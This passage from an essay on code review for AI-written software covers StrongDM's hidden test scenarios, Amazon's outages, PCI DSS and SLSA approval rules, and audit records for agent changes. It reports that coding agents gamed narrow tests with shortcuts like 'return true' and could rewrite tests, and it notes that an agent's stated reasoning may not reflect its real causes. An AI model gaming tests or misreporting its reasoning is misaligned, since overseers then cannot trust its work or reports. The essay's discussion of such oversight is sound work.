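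StrongDM's critics, including CodeRabbit, argue that behavioral tests cover only what someone thought to test. CodeRabbit sells AI code review, so it would benefit if teams believed this.

McCarthy reports that an agent at StrongDM began taking shortcuts early on, such as `return true`, which passes a narrowly written test without doing the work. An agent can also rewrite a test it finds in the repository. The team therefore often keeps its scenarios outside the repository, where the agents writing the code can't see them.

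It also had agents build imitations of services its software connects to, including Slack and Google Drive. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

Repetition helps only if the scenarios differ in ways that matter. A million runs of the shop's invoice export with a single customer would never expose its missing ownership check. The copies of outside services may also be wrong. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents built them from the services' public documentation, and that the team then aimed for full compatibility with popular programs that use those services. That should catch many errors, but software could still pass every scenario and fail with customers wherever a real service behaves differently from its copy.

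StrongDM measures "satisfaction", the share of runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy a user. A language model can help judge this. At 99.9% satisfaction, 10 of 10,000 runs fail. Those failures could be slow pages or leaks of private data, so the team has to look at them as well as the average.

Reviewers also miss things they don't think to look for, as the experiment with the logged password showed. But reading can find code that shouldn't be there, which is hard for tests to do. If someone hides a secret password in the login code, a test scenario would expose it only by happening to use that password, while a reader might just see it. This is a good reason to have something read the code, though an AI reviewer could do some of that reading.

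McCarthy gives no figures for faults that reached customers, so his account is weak evidence about safety. StrongDM's approach is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement, and Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, $1,000 would pay for ten hours of human review, although StrongDM's budget also covers writing the code.

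### Who can repair unread code

If nobody has read the code, there may be no one who can repair it when the agents fail. An agent can often make the repair, but during an outage someone still has to judge whether its explanation and fix are right.

Laycock agrees that teams risk understanding their software less as it grows, and writes, "We need engineers to understand systems, not diffs." She doubts that compulsory pull requests help much, because she thinks developers learn more from working beside someone who is solving a problem than from reading the finished solution.

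She is probably right that pairing teaches more per change, but she gives no measurements, and pairing also takes time. The shop's eight reviewers spend a combined 12 hours a day on reviews. Halving that would free six hours, enough for three pairs to work together for an hour each. A company that drops reviews to save money may not spend the time saved on pairing.

Her alternatives also assume a team whose members work together. Debian's maintainers receive changes from volunteers around the world, many of whom they may never meet, so the finished change is often the first thing a maintainer and a volunteer can discuss. Compulsory review therefore seems easier to replace in a company than in an open-source project.

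### Amazon's outages

News reports in March 2026 presented a series of outages at Amazon as a warning about AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report on an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's retail systems. According to the newspaper, Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get sign-off from more senior engineers on AI-assisted changes.

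Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also relays the Financial Times's claim that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages.

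The senior sign-off rule is therefore unconfirmed. NDTV describes a different rule, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems had to get two people to review each change. This two-reviewer rule is compatible with Amazon's denial if it applied to everyone working on those systems, whether or not they used AI.

NDTV also reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in a March 2 disruption that its AI tool Q helped trigger. It lost 6.3 million in a March 5 outage, which followed a change released without the formal documentation and approval process. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* likewise reports that Amazon traced some failures to missing or bypassed two-person approval.

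If these reports are right, the outages are better evidence for enforcing approvals on critical systems than for special rules about AI-written code. Code review might not have prevented the wiki incident, since by Amazon's account an engineer acted on bad advice.

Amazon had a similar dispute with the Financial Times about an earlier disruption to one cloud service in one region in December 2025. The newspaper blamed AI, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Amazon nevertheless began requiring peer review for access to the live system.

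### What formal rules require

Some teams can't decide this for themselves. Companies that handle card data have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which requires them to review all custom software before release but allows the review to be manual, automated or both. An AI reviewer seems acceptable if it checks the code against secure coding guidelines and looks for existing and emerging vulnerabilities.

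If people do the review, the standard requires that the reviewer know secure coding and not be the original author, and that management approve the code before release. A manager, for this purpose, is anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review needs at least three people. These conditions don't apply to a company that relies only on automated review, so adding a human reviewer can mean more paperwork.

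An automated review doesn't remove the need for approval, though. The standard requires companies to separate development roles from those on the live system, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. In its September 2025 guidance on AI, the PCI Security Standards Council says AI shouldn't give management-level approvals and companies shouldn't fully automate the path from writing code to releasing it. It allows AI to advise the person who decides and to carry out the decision. The guidance isn't binding, but a process like StrongDM's would go against it unless a person approved the release.

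The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main US law on controls over financial reporting, requires managers of public companies to assess those controls but doesn't prescribe code review. A common control is that nobody can approve their own change to a system that produces the accounts. Whether an AI reviewer is enough depends on how the company designed its control and what its auditor accepts. Meta avoids the problem by keeping code for these systems out of RADAR.

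SLSA, a voluntary framework for showing how far people can trust a piece of software, has the clearest rule. Its *Source* defines four levels, and only the highest requires code review. At that level, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, including any edits made during the review. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer can't be one of the two.

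SLSA lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A general coding agent doesn't fit this condition well, because one developer's prompt can determine what it writes. An agent that follows fixed instructions approved by two people is a better candidate, though the framework doesn't cover this case.

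### Who counts as the author

Suppose a dishonest developer at the shop tells an agent to write code that sends customers' card numbers to a server she controls. If the agent counts as the author, she can review the change herself.

The card standard bars the "originating code author" from reviewing, but doesn't define who that is when an agent writes code at someone's request. The council separates duties so that hiding a fraud would require two people to collude. An agent that follows one developer's instructions isn't a second person in that sense, which suggests that the shop should treat the developer as the author and have someone else review the change. GitHub's and GitLab's default rules on agents are consistent with this.

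The question largely doesn't arise under SLSA because its rule is based on how many people are involved. If a developer uploads an agent's code under her own name, one colleague must review it. If the agent uploads the code, two people must review it, and the developer can apparently be one of them. In either case, it isn't enough for one person to direct an agent and approve its work.

### What the audit record should hold

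GitHub calls the pull request an audit log, but an ordinary pull request leaves out much of what an investigator would want to know about an agent's change. A fuller record for the discount-code fix could look like this:

| What to record | Example | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|
| The task and who set it | The bug report, the prompts and the developer's name | Whether the agent did what she asked |
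| The agent and model | Their exact versions, settings and standing instructions | Which other changes came from the same setup |
| The exact change approved | The identifier of the last commit | Whether the code changed after the approval |
| The checks | Results of the tests, scans and AI review, including any that the system skipped | What the passing result covered |
| Who read what | "Read the expiry check and its tests, skimmed the staff page" | How much of the change nobody examined |
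| Who approved it, or which rule did | A colleague's name, or the version of the rule and who signed it | Who is answerable |
| Exceptions | "Administrator bypassed the merge queue at 2 a.m. to end an outage" | Whether emergencies have become routine |

The council recommends logging an AI system's prompts and reasoning where possible, in enough detail to audit how it reached its output. The team should also keep the generated code, since the same prompt can produce different code the next time. An agent's stated reasoning may not be the real cause of what it did, so an investigator should treat it only as a clue. Prompts can contain passwords or customers' data, so the log needs protection too.

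Reviewers are most likely to be careless with the "Who read what" entry. A short sentence is probably enough, and the team can occasionally ask a reviewer to explain a part she says she read.

The hosting service should record as much as possible when the change merges, because people reconstruct events badly after an outage. SLSA requires evidence from its second level up, and that evidence must be created at the time and be hard to tamper with. It also calls for teams to track whether a control stayed on. If a team switches off compulsory review for an afternoon, it can claim continuous review only from a later version of the code, after review resumes.

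Under the card standard, assessors test compliance by starting with recent changes to the live system and tracing each one back to its records. A team can do the same with 20 changes a month. Starting from approved pull requests would miss any change that someone released without approval, like the one reported to have caused Amazon's outage on March 5.
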